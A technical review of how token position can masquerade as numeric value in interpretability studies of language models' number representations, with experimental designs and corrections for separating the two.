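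In Gemma and Qwen, numerals go from one token to two at 10. In Mistral and Phi they go from two to three, because these models use an extra token for the space. Llama 3 uses one token on both sides of 10, so a shift in position can't explain its jump. At 10, the added amount improved the fit, measured by rank correlation, by 0.023 in the instruction-tuned Llama 3, compared with 0.035 to 0.087 in the other four families. That would be consistent with a small contribution from the extra token. At 100, however, the improvement for the same Llama model was 0.319, more than in Mistral, Gemma or Qwen.

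Cacioli concludes that extra tokens amplify the jump but aren't necessary for it. The amplification is doubtful, because the effect grew most between 10 and 100 in Llama, where the number of tokens doesn't change. Most of the jump there must come from the written form of the numerals or the contexts they occur in. For the other models, the experiment can't separate these causes from position.

A control number with the same number of digits addresses the length problem more directly. *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly* (2024) trained probes to recover the two numbers in addition questions. For each question, it also generated a random number, apparently with as many digits as the real ones, and trained a probe to predict it from the same vectors. That probe can use length to estimate the random number's size, but the model has no information about its digits. Probes for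 the real numbers did consistently better, so length can't fully explain their success.

### Numbered lists in ordinary text

Recording numerals from ordinary text instead of artificial prompts weakens the link between position and value but doesn't remove it. Teplica notes that text from the internet often contains numbered lists and tables with numbered rows. In a numbered list, "20" comes after nineteen other items, so it is farther from the start of the list than "2".

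As a rough example, suppose that every item takes 15 tokens and that the model reads the first 1,024 tokens of each document. Item 1 can be anywhere, while item 20 can't come before position 285 and item 40 can't come before position 585. If each item is equally likely to be at any position open to it, the average positions are about 512, 654 and 804. In GPT-2, the averaged vectors for 1, 20 and 40 would then include different mixtures of position vectors, with later positions on average for larger numbers.

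The strength of the effect depends on how researchers prepare the text. If they cut a long document into pieces at arbitrary places, a piece can begin with item 30, which weakens the relation between value and position. Numerals outside lists, such as prices and ages, weaken it further. Before looking at any vectors, researchers can check the size of the problem by plotting the average position of each value in the sample.

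### How rotary models can carry position

In a rotary model, position can enter a numeral's vector only through the layers' outputs. Attention can add positional information because later tokens have more earlier tokens to attend to.

Transformers can learn position even when trained without a position encoding. In *Transformer Language Models without Positional Encodings Still Learn Positional Information* (2022), a probe recovered absolute position from the internal vectors of such a model with 1.3 billion parameters. The information appeared over the first few layers, and the paper conjectures that attention lets the model estimate how many tokens precede the current one. *The Impact of Positional Encoding on Length Generalization in Transformers* (2023) supports this by proving that suitable weights can recover absolute position in the first layer, though it doesn't prove that training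 always finds them.

The simplest version of the mechanism needs only a start marker and a head that attends equally to every token available. At position $i$ there are $i+1$ tokens to attend to, counting the marker at position 0 and the current token. The marker's value vector, which is the same in every text, therefore enters the output with weight $1/(i+1)$. In the prompt "0 1 2 3 4 5", the weights are:

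| Numeral | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on the start marker | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.14 |

The six numerals are now in order along one direction, and the gaps shrink as the numbers grow. This looks like a compressed number line, but the table would be the same for any other six tokens.

The earlier tokens can also create order within a single prompt. Suppose a head averages all the value vectors so far, and these vectors are perpendicular and equally long. The averages over the first $i$ and the first $j$ tokens then have cosine similarity $\sqrt{i/j}$ for $i<j$, because they share $i$ of their terms. The similarity is 0.91 after 5 and 6 tokens, and 0.50 after 5 and 20. Nearby positions therefore get similar vectors even though the tokens are unrelated. *Position Information Emerges in Causal Transformers Without Positional Encodings* likewise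 traces the position signal to the similarity of nearby vectors. Smoothly falling similarity is enough for PCA to produce an arch, so this mechanism can arrange a list of unrelated tokens along a curve.

Rotary encoding doesn't remove either effect. Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri (2026), in *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?*, start from the ideal case in which the attention score depends only on distance, as $f(i-j)$. The weight that the token at position $i$ gives to the one at position $j$ is then

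$$\frac{\exp f(i-j)}{\exp f(0) + \exp f(1) + \dots + \exp f(i)} .$$

Pairs of tokens the same distance apart have the same numerator in their attention weights, but the denominator has more terms at later positions, so the weight also depends on absolute position. If distant tokens get low enough scores, the denominator soon stops growing and the effect fades.

To measure the position signal in real models, Ruscio and colleagues predicted attention from distance alone, then added the absolute positions of both tokens and recorded how much more of the variance they could explain. The table gives the average gain for tokens in different parts of the text:

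| Position of the attending token | Llama 3.2 3B | Mistral 7B | Qwen 2.5 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–4 | 0.296 | 0.313 | 0.254 |
| 5–11 | 0.080 | 0.070 | 0.065 |
| 12–24 | 0.032 | 0.036 | 0.027 |
| 25–49 | 0.016 | 0.017 | 0.016 |

Most of the positional signal is in the first few tokens, and little is left after the first 25. Position is therefore most easily mistaken for number structure in a short list at the start of a prompt. Results for Llama were almost the same with random tokens as with natural text, so the signal doesn't depend on what the text is about.

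Ruscio and colleagues then let every token attend to the whole text, which makes the number of terms in the denominator the same at every position. Among the first five tokens, this removed about 62% of the gain in Llama, 49% in Mistral and 80% in Qwen. They attribute the rest to position signals already in the residual stream. The split is approximate because the models were not trained with this kind of attention.

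Part of the remaining signal comes from the first token. The token at position 0 can attend only to itself, so its vector at each layer depends on that token alone. In Llama and Mistral, this token is always the same start marker, and its vectors were identical across all eight prompts tested. They are about 14 times as long as a typical vector later in the sequence. In Llama, replacing the marker's embedding with that of a random token reduced the remaining signal among the first five tokens by 40%. The source of the other 60% is unknown.

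These experiments measured attention, not the vectors of numerals, so they don't show how much position would contribute to a PCA plot of number values. Sun and colleagues come closer to answering that. In Gemma 2 2B, which also uses rotary encoding, they looked for autoencoder latents whose directions track the distance from the start of the text, the last full stop or the last line break. Latents for the distance from the start occur throughout the network, while those for sentences and paragraphs are prominent only before layer 10. A numeral's vector can therefore encode its position in both the sentence and the whole text.

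A rotary model need not carry a strong position signal in every layer. *SWAN-GPT* (2025) alternates layers that have no position encoding with rotary layers that attend only to nearby tokens. Probes found little position information in the layers without encoding, though they could read position, within the training length, from a model that had no encoding in any layer. *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (2025) reports that causal attention doesn't amount to a full position encoding. On data that favoured certain positions, a causal model without position encoding learned a preference only for the start of the sequence, while models with sinusoidal or rotary encoding could learn a preference for either end.

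*Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* points out that a probe can easily read position from a vector even when position accounts for little of the vector's variance. Such a small position component would hardly affect the leading directions of a PCA plot, but a probe for number value trained on ascending lists could still rely on it. Measuring the component in deeper layers requires separating it from the content of the text. *Exploring Context Window of Large Language Models via Decomposed Positional Vectors* (2024) does this, and a later section explains how.

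### Has position misled a published number study?

Nobody seems to have traced a published number result back to sequence position. Mistaking position for number structure is still a risk because of how transformers work. The closest documented problem concerns the length of numerals.

In *Number Representations in LLMs*, AlQuabeh, Bojkovic and colleagues (2025) looked for a number line in several models. They used prompts of the form "a=a, b=b, c=c, x=", with numbers in place of the letters, and recorded the vector at the final equals sign. The numbers ran from 1 to 20 and then clustered around larger powers of ten. As a control, they replaced the numbers with random letter strings with the same token counts. They treated each string as a number in base 26, with an arbitrary value for each letter, so a string's "value" depended mostly on its length.

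They then measured how well the first principal component put the inputs in order, on a scale where 1 is perfect:

| Model | Numbers | Letter strings |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | 0.95 | 0.11 |
| LLaMA 2 7B | 0.97 | 0.45 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.93 | 0.57 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 0.94 | 0.89 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.96 | 0.89 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.41 | 0.56 |

In Pythia and Mistral, meaningless strings are ordered almost as well as numbers. Length alone can produce most of this order, so the high scores for numbers in these two models are weak evidence of a number line. Length also grows roughly with the logarithm of a number's value, so it could contribute to the compression that AlQuabeh and colleagues report. But in GPT-2 Large, length explains very little.

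AlQuabeh and colleagues point out that the first component holds more of the variance for numbers than for letters in every model, for example 31% against 16% in Pythia. This suggests some structure specific to numbers, but not necessarily a line ordered by size. Position itself probably isn't the main cause of the order. A longer final number pushes the equals sign later, but so do the other three numbers in the prompt, which are random. Attention may simply pass on the length of the string.

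In other cases, researchers suspected position and ruled it out. Teplica found an attention head in Distil-GPT2 that, at each number in an ascending sequence, attended to the number one lower and, less strongly, to the numbers 11 lower, 21 lower and so on. In such a sequence, the number 11 lower is also 11 tokens back, so the head's attention could have depended on either value or distance. Teplica shuffled the numbers in one test and put other text between them in another. The head still attended to the numbers 11 and 21 lower, wherever they appeared, so its attention depended on value.

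*Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models* (2024) examined a similar question for lists of things rather than numbers. It found a direction that marked whether an item was mentioned first, second or third, but that direction could have been encoding token position. Extra text in front of an item changed its token position but not its place in the order. After evening out the differences in token position, the paper concluded that the direction didn't simply encode absolute position.

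## How can an experiment keep position and number value apart?

An experiment can keep every numeral at the same position or vary position independently of value. Keeping position constant is simpler and removes the confound completely. Varying position takes more runs, but it shows how strong the position signal is and whether the number structure persists when a numeral changes position.

### One position for every numeral

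Experiments usually fix the position with a carrier sentence, such as "The number 7 is a quantity", in which only the numeral changes. If every numeral is a single token, its position and the tokens before it stay the same, so any difference between the vectors for 7 and 8 must come from the numeral itself. Kantamneni and Tegmark's addition prompts use this approach. It also rules out position signals that build up through attention, so it works for rotary models as well as for GPT-2.

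A study can use several carrier sentences, each with the numeral at a different position. If every value appears equally often in every carrier, the difference between two values' average activations is an average of differences within carriers, where both values occupy the same position.

The method fails if numerals take different numbers of tokens. *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly* used a fixed question, "What is the sum of a and b?", and recorded the vector at each number's last digit. LLaMA 2 gives every digit its own token, and the numbers had 2 to 10 digits, with equally many of each length. The probes predicted each number's logarithm. If the numbers of each length are evenly distributed, length alone accounts for about 99% of the variance in these logarithms, so a high overall score is weak evidence that a probe reads anything beyond length. After the first layer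 of the 7B model, the probe gave similar predictions for all numbers of the same length. By layer 10, its predictions followed the exact values closely. Scoring the probe separately for each length would show this difference.

Another option is to use numbers of only one length. *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025) gave a model additions of three-digit numbers in the form "a+b=" and recorded the vector at the equals sign. In deeper layers, the PCA projections of these vectors formed a circle arranged by the hundreds digit of the correct answer. If all the three-digit numbers take the same number of tokens, the equals sign is always at the same position, so its position can't produce the circle.

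Position can also stay fixed inside a list. Chowdhury, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Structure-Aware Numerical Reasoning in LLaMA 3.1-8B*, gave the model lists of 29 numbers between 0 and 999, separated by commas. Each number and each comma is one token, so the 14th number is always at position 27 and the 29th at position 57. The lists move up and down in small, irregular steps, so position doesn't indicate value. A linear probe at position 57 predicted the last number, and one at position 27 predicted the step from the 13th number to the 14th. On 500 lists left out of training, both probes reached $R^2$ scores close to 1 in their best layers. Position can't have helped either probe, because it was the same in every list.

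As a control, Chowdhury and colleagues tried to read each quantity from the other position, and report that this worked poorly. That is surprising for the last number. Numbers in the same list tend to be close together (409 at position 27 and 450 at position 57 in the paper's example), so a probe that reads the 14th number should also be able to guess the 29th fairly well. One figure caption describes the control probes as trained on shuffled labels, which would explain the poor scores but would be a weaker control. The probe at position 57 may still partly read the general level of the list rather than the numeral itself.

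Testing numbers at only one position also doesn't show whether the same structure exists at other positions. For example, a probe that works at position 57 could fail at position 5.

### Prompts that differ in one token

A stricter version of the carrier sentence works even when the surrounding texts are long and varied. In *Copied, Mixed or Computed?*, Shalev Merin (2026) made ten copies of each word problem that differed only in the last digit of one number. The four models in the study give each digit its own token, so the ten prompts are identical except at one token. Any difference between their later vectors must come from that digit.

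Shalev Merin then subtracted the average of the ten vectors from each of them. At the entrance to GPT-2, the vector for digit $d$ at position $m$ would become

$$\big(e(d) + p_m\big) - \frac{1}{10}\sum_{c=0}^{9}\big(e(c) + p_m\big) = e(d) - \bar e ,$$

where $\bar e$ is the average embedding of the ten digits. The position vector drops out, and so does everything else that the ten prompts share.

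The subtraction made probes much more accurate. At the last token of the prompt, well after the number, an ordinary probe identified the digit 12% to 27% of the time, where chance is 10%. A probe trained on the subtracted vectors averaged 79% to 88% in three of the models and reached 92% to 97% in the fourth. Both were tested on kinds of problem that weren't in their training data. Even with 45,000 training questions, the best ordinary probe reached only 52%. A failed probe is therefore weak evidence that a later token holds no information about a numeral.

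A successful probe can mislead too. The minimal-pair method also recovered a number from an irrelevant sentence, and even a colour word, so decoding a numeral at the end of a prompt may show only that attention copied it there.

This method tests whether the vectors encode the digit, not whether they are arranged by value. The probe's mistakes were no closer to the correct digit than random guesses, so it was apparently distinguishing ten separate digits rather than measuring magnitude. The method also needs all ten versions of a prompt, so it can't decode a new prompt without the other nine.

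### Every numeral at every position

A crossed design puts every numeral at every position under study. With 100 numerals and 50 positions, that makes 5,000 combinations, which takes little compute. The text before the numeral can differ between positions, but at a given position it must be the same for all numerals, or at least sampled in the same way.

If every numeral appears at every position, averaging over positions gives vectors that differ only by value, and averaging over numerals gives vectors that differ only by position. Researchers can plot both sets and compare how spread out they are. A curve in the first set can't come from position. But averages don't show whether the two properties interact. If the vectors for numbers form a circle at positions 1 to 10 and a line at positions 40 to 50, averaging over positions gives a blend that doesn't occur at any position. Plotting the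 numerals separately at each position can reveal such differences.

Lists need more care. Rotating a list (0 1 2 3 4 5, then 1 2 3 4 5 0, and so on) puts every numeral at every position once, but 3 still follows 2 in five of the six lists. Attention can carry information from the 2 into the vector for the 3, so their order could survive. These six lists avoid that:

| 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | 6th |
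|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 5 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 0 | 5 |
| 3 | 4 | 2 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 5 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 2 |

Each numeral appears once in every column and comes directly after every other numeral exactly once. But the last numeral in a list can still be worked out from the five before it, whose sum is 15 minus its value. Drawing each list from a larger pool of numerals would weaken this relation.

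### Shuffled and reversed lists

Random shuffling approximates a crossed design over many lists, but in a single shuffled list of six, value and position can be strongly correlated by chance. Over 100 shuffled lists, each numeral's average position typically differs from the middle of the list by about 0.17 places, compared with up to 2.5 places in an ascending list.

A reversed list alone doesn't remove the confound. In "5 4 3 2 1 0", position still determines value, only in the opposite direction. Averaging each numeral over an ascending and a reversed list doesn't fully solve the problem either. With the start marker at position 0, numeral $n$ is at position $n+1$ in one list and $6-n$ in the other. Its average position is 3.5 for every $n$, so a position signal that advances along a straight line cancels. A circular signal with speed $\omega$ does not:

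$$\cos\omega(n+1) + \cos\omega(6-n) = 2\cos(3.5\,\omega)\,\cos\omega(n-2.5).$$

The sine coordinate depends on $n$ in the same way, so the circle collapses to a line. On this line, 0 and 5 share a point, as do 1 and 4, and 2 and 3. If a plot separates the middle values from the extreme ones, the separation could therefore still come from position.

Reversed lists are more useful for testing a probe trained on ascending ones. Suppose that its reading is a mixture of value and position, with weight $\alpha$ on value:

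$$\text{reading} = \alpha\, n + (1-\alpha)(\text{position} - 1).$$

On ascending lists, this equals $n$ for any $\alpha$. On reversed lists, it becomes $(2\alpha - 1)\,n + 5(1-\alpha)$. The slope is 1 if the probe uses only value, −1 if it uses only position, and 0 if it uses both equally.

A partial shuffle can single out one place in the text. *The Readout Shortcut* (2026) compares written-out arithmetic reasoning in its original order with versions that are fully shuffled, shuffled except for the end, or rearranged to move material to the front. Shuffling all but the last numeral in a list would show how much the last numeral's vector depends on the order of the earlier ones.

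Researchers can also set position against content and see which one determines the model's answer. In *Shifting Mechanisms*, Enouen and Galhotra (2026) gave models prompts that assigned objects to boxes, then asked where one object was. They copied the model's internal state from one prompt into another, building the two prompts so that the object's place in the list and its identity led to different answers. Across 29 tasks, place in the list accounted for 65% of the classifiable answers in Qwen 2.5 72B but only 22% in the smallest Gemma 4 model. These tasks don't involve number values, but the same design would work with shuffled numerals. The large difference between models also suggests that researchers shouldn't assume a result about position in one model holds in another.

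### Filler text before the numeral

Varying the amount of text before a list seems to separate position from value. If the number of filler tokens before "0 1 2 3 4 5" varies from 0 to 99, the correlation between value and sequence position across many prompts falls from 1 to about 0.06.

Even with filler, 3 still comes one token after 2 in every prompt, so each value's average position is one token later than the previous value's. The average activations therefore advance along the axis of a position helix as much as they would without filler. Filler works better when each prompt contains only one numeral and the amount of filler doesn't depend on the numeral's value, because all values then have the same distribution of positions.

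Long filler can also weaken or simplify the position signal. In the rotary models that Ruscio and colleagues measured, the effect of absolute position on attention mostly disappeared after the first 25 tokens. In OpenAI's GPT-2 models, a hundred tokens of filler move the numerals past the irregular start of the helix. The filler should contain no numbers, since attention could copy them into the numeral's vector.

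Adding filler before a sentence doesn't change the numeral's distance from the start of that sentence or its place in a list. Models represent these positions too, so the experiment also has to vary the text between the last full stop and the numeral.

### Words in place of numerals

If a list of unrelated words gives the same curve as a list of numerals, the curve can arise without number values. The words must occupy the same positions as the numerals, take the same number of tokens, and have no familiar order, which rules out letters, weekdays and months. The test needs many random word lists, because differences between the words in a single list could hide a position curve that would appear with more similar tokens, such as numerals. Averaging over the lists removes those differences and gives an estimate of the position curve.

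Cacioli's study of jumps at 10 and 100 included a control with invented words. Seventeen words, such as "glorp" and "blicket", replaced the numerals from 4 to 20 in the carrier sentences. Their vectors showed no significant order in any of the six models. When Cacioli added a text before each sentence giving the order of the words, the vectors showed a strong order. In Phi-3.5-mini, the distances between the vectors had a rank correlation of up to 0.97 with the differences in the words' rank.

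The first result shows that the carrier sentences don't create an ordered geometry by themselves. The second shows that a model can build one from the prompt alone, without any number tokens. If the introductory text listed the words from lowest to highest, each word's rank was also its position in that text, so the vectors could reflect either. Listing the words in random order and stating their ranks separately would distinguish rank from position.

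### Changing the spacing

When the vectors of a list show a repeating pattern, changing the number of tokens between numerals can reveal whether it follows position or value. If the numerals are $s$ tokens apart, a positional pattern that repeats every $T$ tokens repeats every $T/s$ numerals. The fastest circle in the sinusoidal formula has a period of 6.28 tokens:

| Tokens from one numeral to the next | Positional period of 6.28 tokens | Value period of 10 |
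|---|---|---|
| 1 (numerals adjacent) | 6.28 numerals | 10 numerals |
| 2 (a comma in between) | 3.14 numerals | 10 numerals |
| 3 (two tokens in between) | 2.09 numerals | 10 numerals |

Adding commas between numerals doesn't change a pattern in value, because 13 is still ten more than 3. The reverse test keeps the numerals adjacent but increases them in steps of three (0, 3, 6, 9). The positional period stays at 6.28 numerals, while a value period of 10 shrinks to 3.33 numerals.

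The numerals can't be spaced too far apart. At four tokens per numeral, the positional period would be 1.57 numerals, which is too short to observe with one measurement per numeral and would appear as a false period of about 2.75 numerals. It helps to calculate the expected period before running the model.

A positional period close to 10 is harder to recognise. The albert-base-v2 circle that repeats every 10.4 tokens would have a period of 10.4 numerals when the numerals are adjacent and 5.2 when commas separate them. Adding commas would move it from near the base-ten peak at 10 to near the one at 5, so a new peak near 5 could reflect either position or number value. The peak near 10 is more informative because it should shrink if position supplied part of it.

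Changing the spacing between numerals is less informative for a short list in GPT-2, where the main positional period is around 500 tokens. Even 100 adjacent numerals cover only about a fifth of a turn. Adding commas would make the list cover about two fifths, so a researcher would have to look for a longer arc instead of a shorter period. In rotary models, the position signal that comes from attention doesn't have to repeat at all. Commas also change which tokens attention can use, so a small change in the curve isn't enough to show that the curve is positional.

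### A worked case: 26 numbers in five sentences

*Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* (Cacioli, 2026) combines several of these controls. Under Weber's law, the smallest difference people can notice between two quantities grows in proportion to their size, which would fit a mental number line that compresses large values. Cacioli asked whether language models space numbers in the same way.

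The study used 26 values from 1 to 1,000 and put each one into the same five carrier sentences. The main models were the instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. At each layer, Cacioli averaged each value's five vectors and measured the distances between all 325 pairs of averages. In both models, these distances matched differences between the values' logarithms better than differences between the values themselves at all 16 layers in the main analysis. In Llama's best layers, the rank correlations were 0.93 to 0.96 with the logarithmic differences and 0.51 to 0.69 with the plain differences.

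Most of the study's controls address something other than position:

| Control | Result | What it bears on |
|---|---|---|
| Same five sentences for every value | Distances agreed closely from sentence to sentence | Position, if numerals are single tokens |
| Single-token numerals only | Fit changed by 0.006 | Tokenization |
| Number of digits compared with logarithm of value | 8–15% of the variance against 55–63% | Written length, and position in Mistral |
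| Shuffled magnitudes | Distances followed the numeral (0.93), not the sentence (about 0) | Sentence context, including position in it |
| 26 nouns matched to the numerals in frequency | No number-like gradient | Word frequency |
| Permutation test | Match with logarithms significant | Chance |

In Llama, 25 of the 26 values are single tokens, so the carrier sentences rule out position as an explanation for all but one of them. In Mistral, the last token, where Cacioli recorded the vector, is three positions later for 1000 than for 7. The comparison between digits and logarithms is therefore the most relevant control for position there, and it suggests that length explains some of the geometry but not most of it.

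The single-token check removes only one value in Llama, and Mistral has no single-token numerals to test, so the check is weak evidence for Cacioli's conclusion that tokenization can be ruled out as an explanation. Prompting a trained model also can't show how tokenization shaped what it learned. Fu and colleagues tested this by training models on six-digit addition with two tokenizers. The model that read numbers in three-digit chunks developed peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10, while the one with single tokens for most six-digit numbers did not.

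The permutation test reassigns the values to the vectors at random 10,000 times and checks how often the match with the logarithms is as good as the real one. It also takes into account that the 325 distances come from only 26 vectors. But like Kantamneni and Tegmark's fit to numbers in a random order, it can't detect a position confound.

Cacioli planned to check for effects of position by repeating the analysis at the last token of each sentence, but did not run this check and argues that the results are too consistent for it to matter. For Llama, the carrier sentences already show that position didn't produce the order. The check would have shown whether the order persists at a later token.

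### Holding out numerals and positions

Cacioli also trained a linear probe to predict the logarithm of each value, and it scored a perfect $R^2$ of 1.0 at every layer. Cacioli warns that this score reflects the number of dimensions, not the quality of the model's number representation. The probe has 4,096 weights, one for each entry in a vector, but only 26 examples to fit. Unless some of the vectors are linear combinations of others, some set of weights will fit any 26 labels perfectly, so the probe would score just as well with random labels or with 26 nouns in place of the numerals.

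Cacioli checked that the first principal component of the 26 averages followed the logarithm of the value, with a correlation above 0.80. This is reasonable when position is fixed, but it would prove little in an ascending list.

A better test is to train the probe on 20 of the numerals and test it on the other six. Random labels give the probe no rule that carries over to a numeral it hasn't seen. Testing on new prompts with the same numerals is not enough, because the probe can memorise each numeral's label. Chowdhury and colleagues tested their probes on new lists, but the steps they decoded took only about 18 different values, all of which would also have occurred in training. Their result shows that a probe can decode the step, but not that the steps lie in order along a line.

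Holding out numerals doesn't remove a position confound, however, because a held-out 3 in an ascending list still stands between 2 and 4. The test needs new positions as well, and a crossed design provides every combination:

| | Positions used in training | New positions |
|---|---|---|
| **Numerals used in training** | Training data | Does the reading survive a move? |
| **New numerals** | Is there a general rule for value? | Does the rule hold at other positions? |

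A poor score at new positions can have two causes. At the entrance to GPT-2, moving a numeral from position $m$ to position $m'$ changes the reading of a probe with weights $w$ by

$$w \cdot (p_{m'} - p_m),$$

which is the same for every numeral. A probe that really reads value can therefore be wrong by a constant amount at a new position while still putting the numerals in the right order. A probe that reads only position gives all numerals at the new position the same score. Measuring the correlation with value separately at each position distinguishes the two cases, which a single overall error would mix together.

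The range of training positions also matters. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) trained models to report on individual neurons at a chosen token, and in one experiment limited training to tokens near the end of the input. The models then failed when tested over a longer stretch, which the paper attributes to a positional bias created by the restriction. A number probe trained on a narrow range of positions could fail in the same way. Training the probe on widely spread positions, then testing it on held-out positions both between these and past the last one, would show whether it fails at all new positions or only at those outside its training range.

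## How can position be removed from activations already recorded?

Researchers can subtract a position signal from recorded vectors or project it out, but they need data that show how the vectors change with position while value stays fixed. If every numeral occurred at only one position, as in an ascending list, no calculation on those recordings can separate position from value. Researchers may still be able to rerun the model with changed position vectors and see whether the curve changes too.

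### Splitting each vector into parts

Let $x_{nm}$ be the vector recorded for the numeral with value $n$ at position $m$. The two-way decomposition writes it as

$$x_{nm} = \mu + a_n + b_m + c_{nm} .$$

Here $\mu$ is the average of all the vectors. The value effect $a_n$ is the average for numeral $n$ over all positions, minus $\mu$, and the position effect $b_m$ is the average at position $m$ over all numerals, minus $\mu$. The interaction $c_{nm}$ is the remainder, which measures how the effect of value differs between positions.

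Suppose that three numerals each occur at three positions, and that one coordinate of their vectors has these values:

| Numeral | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 8 |
| 1 | 7 | 10 | 13 | 10 |
| 2 | 8 | 12 | 16 | 12 |
| **Average** | 7 | 10 | 13 | 10 |

The value effects are −2, 0 and 2, and the position effects are −3, 0 and 3. For numeral 2 at position 3, the mean and the two effects add up to 15, so the interaction there is 1.

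This works because the design is balanced, meaning that every numeral occurs equally often at every position. If numeral 2 had never occurred at position 3, its average would be 10, and it would seem to have the same value effect as numeral 1.

In a balanced design, the variance also splits exactly into shares for value (29% in the table), position (66%) and their interaction (5%). *Everyone Was Right* applies a similar decomposition to words and word classes, but first divides each coordinate by its standard deviation. Without this step, the few coordinates of transformer vectors that have very large means and variances would dominate the result. The shares for value and position can therefore depend heavily on how researchers scale the coordinates.

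A small interaction means that the effects of value and position add. *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026) uses the interaction's share of the variance to test whether the effects of task and token add in the same way.

A large interaction can carry information that the model uses. Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Causal and Interpretable Structures in LLM Compositional Tasks*, decomposed the vectors of Llama 3.1 8B on prompts with three months, such as "between January and March" followed by "the same time as between May and". They used all 1,728 combinations of months and kept the other variable words at a constant number of tokens so that position could not become a confound. Removing the interaction between the first two months, which encodes the interval, sharply reduced accuracy when done around layers 15 to 17. The other two pairwise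 interactions were also neatly organised, but removing them made little difference. The model could likewise use or ignore an interaction between value and position, and the size of the interaction alone doesn't show which.

### Why an ascending list can't be split

In the ascending list "0 1 2", numeral 0 occurs only at position 1, numeral 1 at position 2 and numeral 2 at position 3. The only recordings from the table are then 6, 10 and 16. Give each value effect the number of the position where its numeral stands, so that the recorded vectors are

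$$x_k = \mu + a_k + b_k + c_{kk} .$$

Now choose any vectors $s_k$ that sum to zero, and replace $a_k$ with $a_k + s_k$ and $b_k$ with $b_k - s_k$. Every recorded vector stays the same:

$$\mu + (a_k + s_k) + (b_k - s_k) + c_{kk} = x_k .$$

With $s_k = b_k$, the position effect disappears and value accounts for everything, while with $s_k = -a_k$, value accounts for nothing. Any method that uses only the recordings, such as PCA, probes or Fourier spectra, receives the same input in both cases, so it must give the same output. More lists of the same kind don't help, even without an interaction. Lu and Guo compare this to addition, where 3 + 6 and 4 + 5 both make 9, so the total doesn't reveal which two numbers were added.

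Information from outside the recordings can settle which part of an activation comes from position. GPT-2's input is the sum of a token embedding and a position embedding, both stored in the model's weights, so subtracting the position embedding recovers the token embedding exactly. Deeper layers have no stored position vectors to subtract.

### Position and context in GPT-2

Song and Zhong (2023), in *Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context*, applied a two-way decomposition to trained transformers, including GPT-2. They took many texts, called contexts, and wrote the vector at position $t$ of context $c$ as

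$$h_{c,t} = \mu + \text{pos}_t + \text{ctx}_c + \text{resid}_{c,t} .$$

The position part $\text{pos}_t$ is the average activation at position $t$ over all contexts, minus the overall mean. The context part $\text{ctx}_c$ is the average activation over all positions in context $c$, minus the same mean. Both parts are computed separately for each layer.

The position parts formed a smooth, low-dimensional curve, often a spiral, and this shape persisted across layers. The context parts clustered by topic and were nearly perpendicular to the position parts. Song and Zhong left out the first token, which is also an outlier in GPT-2's position embeddings. A transformer they trained on addition did not have smooth position parts, so a jagged pattern in an arithmetic model doesn't rule out position.

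The second factor in this decomposition is the whole text, not the token or its value. If numerals occur at random positions in ordinary text, most information about their values ends up in the residual, which Song and Zhong barely studied. If every text is the list "0 1 2 3 4 5", the value effects go entirely into $\text{pos}_t$. A helix in $\text{pos}_t$ is therefore evidence of a position signal only if the tokens vary independently of position.

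*Exploring Context Window of Large Language Models via Decomposed Positional Vectors* builds on this method but uses only two parts. It averages the vectors at each position over about 32,000 text samples of equal length to get a positional vector, and calls what remains after subtracting it the "semantic vector". The models were versions of TinyLlama, a language model with 1.1 billion parameters, with different position encodings or none. After the first layer, only about the first four positions had clearly distinct positional vectors. By the seventh layer, the positional vectors were spread out evenly along the sequence. The amount of positional information to remove from a numeral's activation can therefore change considerably within a few layers.

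### Subtracting the mean for each position

The simplest correction is to average all the vectors at a position and subtract that average from each of them. In a balanced crossed design, this gives

$$x_{nm} - (\mu + b_m) = a_n + c_{nm} ,$$

so the value effect remains intact, together with the interaction. Shalev Merin's prompts that differ in one digit allow the same subtraction.

In an ascending list, each position contains only one value, so subtracting the position's average also removes the whole effect of the value. This leaves zero for every numeral if all the prompts are identical, or only the effects of the surrounding text if that text varies. The resulting plot would have no number curve even if the model represented number very well.

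Partial confounding causes a less obvious error. Suppose that each numeral is at its usual place in the list for a share $s$ of its occurrences and is otherwise spread evenly over the positions, with no interaction. The average at the position where numeral $k$ usually stands then includes $s\,a_k$. After the subtraction, numeral $n$ at that position has the vector

$$a_n - s\,a_k .$$

The correction removes the real position effect but adds a reversed copy of the number structure that varies with position. Averaging over all occurrences of $n$ leaves $(1-s^2)\,a_n$, where $a_n$ is the value effect and $s$ is the share of occurrences at the usual place. The value effect keeps 75% of its length if half of the occurrences are at the usual place, but only 19% if 90% are.

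One way around this is to estimate the position averages from other texts. Yedidia gave GPT-2 small one word repeated 1,024 times and subtracted the mean over all positions from each position's vector. The result was almost the same whichever word was repeated. Since no numerals are involved, subtracting these vectors from the activations for a numeral list can't remove a value effect by accident. But the correction works only if position affects numerals in a list the same way it affects a repeated word, and attention may work quite differently in the two cases.

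Averages from ordinary text can also contain more than position. Sentences tend to begin with certain kinds of words, so the averages at early positions include some grammar. But subtracting them can leave a good deal of content. After Lu and Guo subtracted their position averages, the vectors still clustered into nouns, adjectives and verbs.

*Bi-Orthogonal Factor Decomposition for Vision Transformers* (2026) used the same correction for models that divide an image into patches and process them much like tokens. It averaged the vectors at each patch position over 5,000 images and subtracted that average from each vector. Linear probes could identify a patch's position almost perfectly from the original vectors in early layers. After the subtraction, they did no better than chance in any layer.

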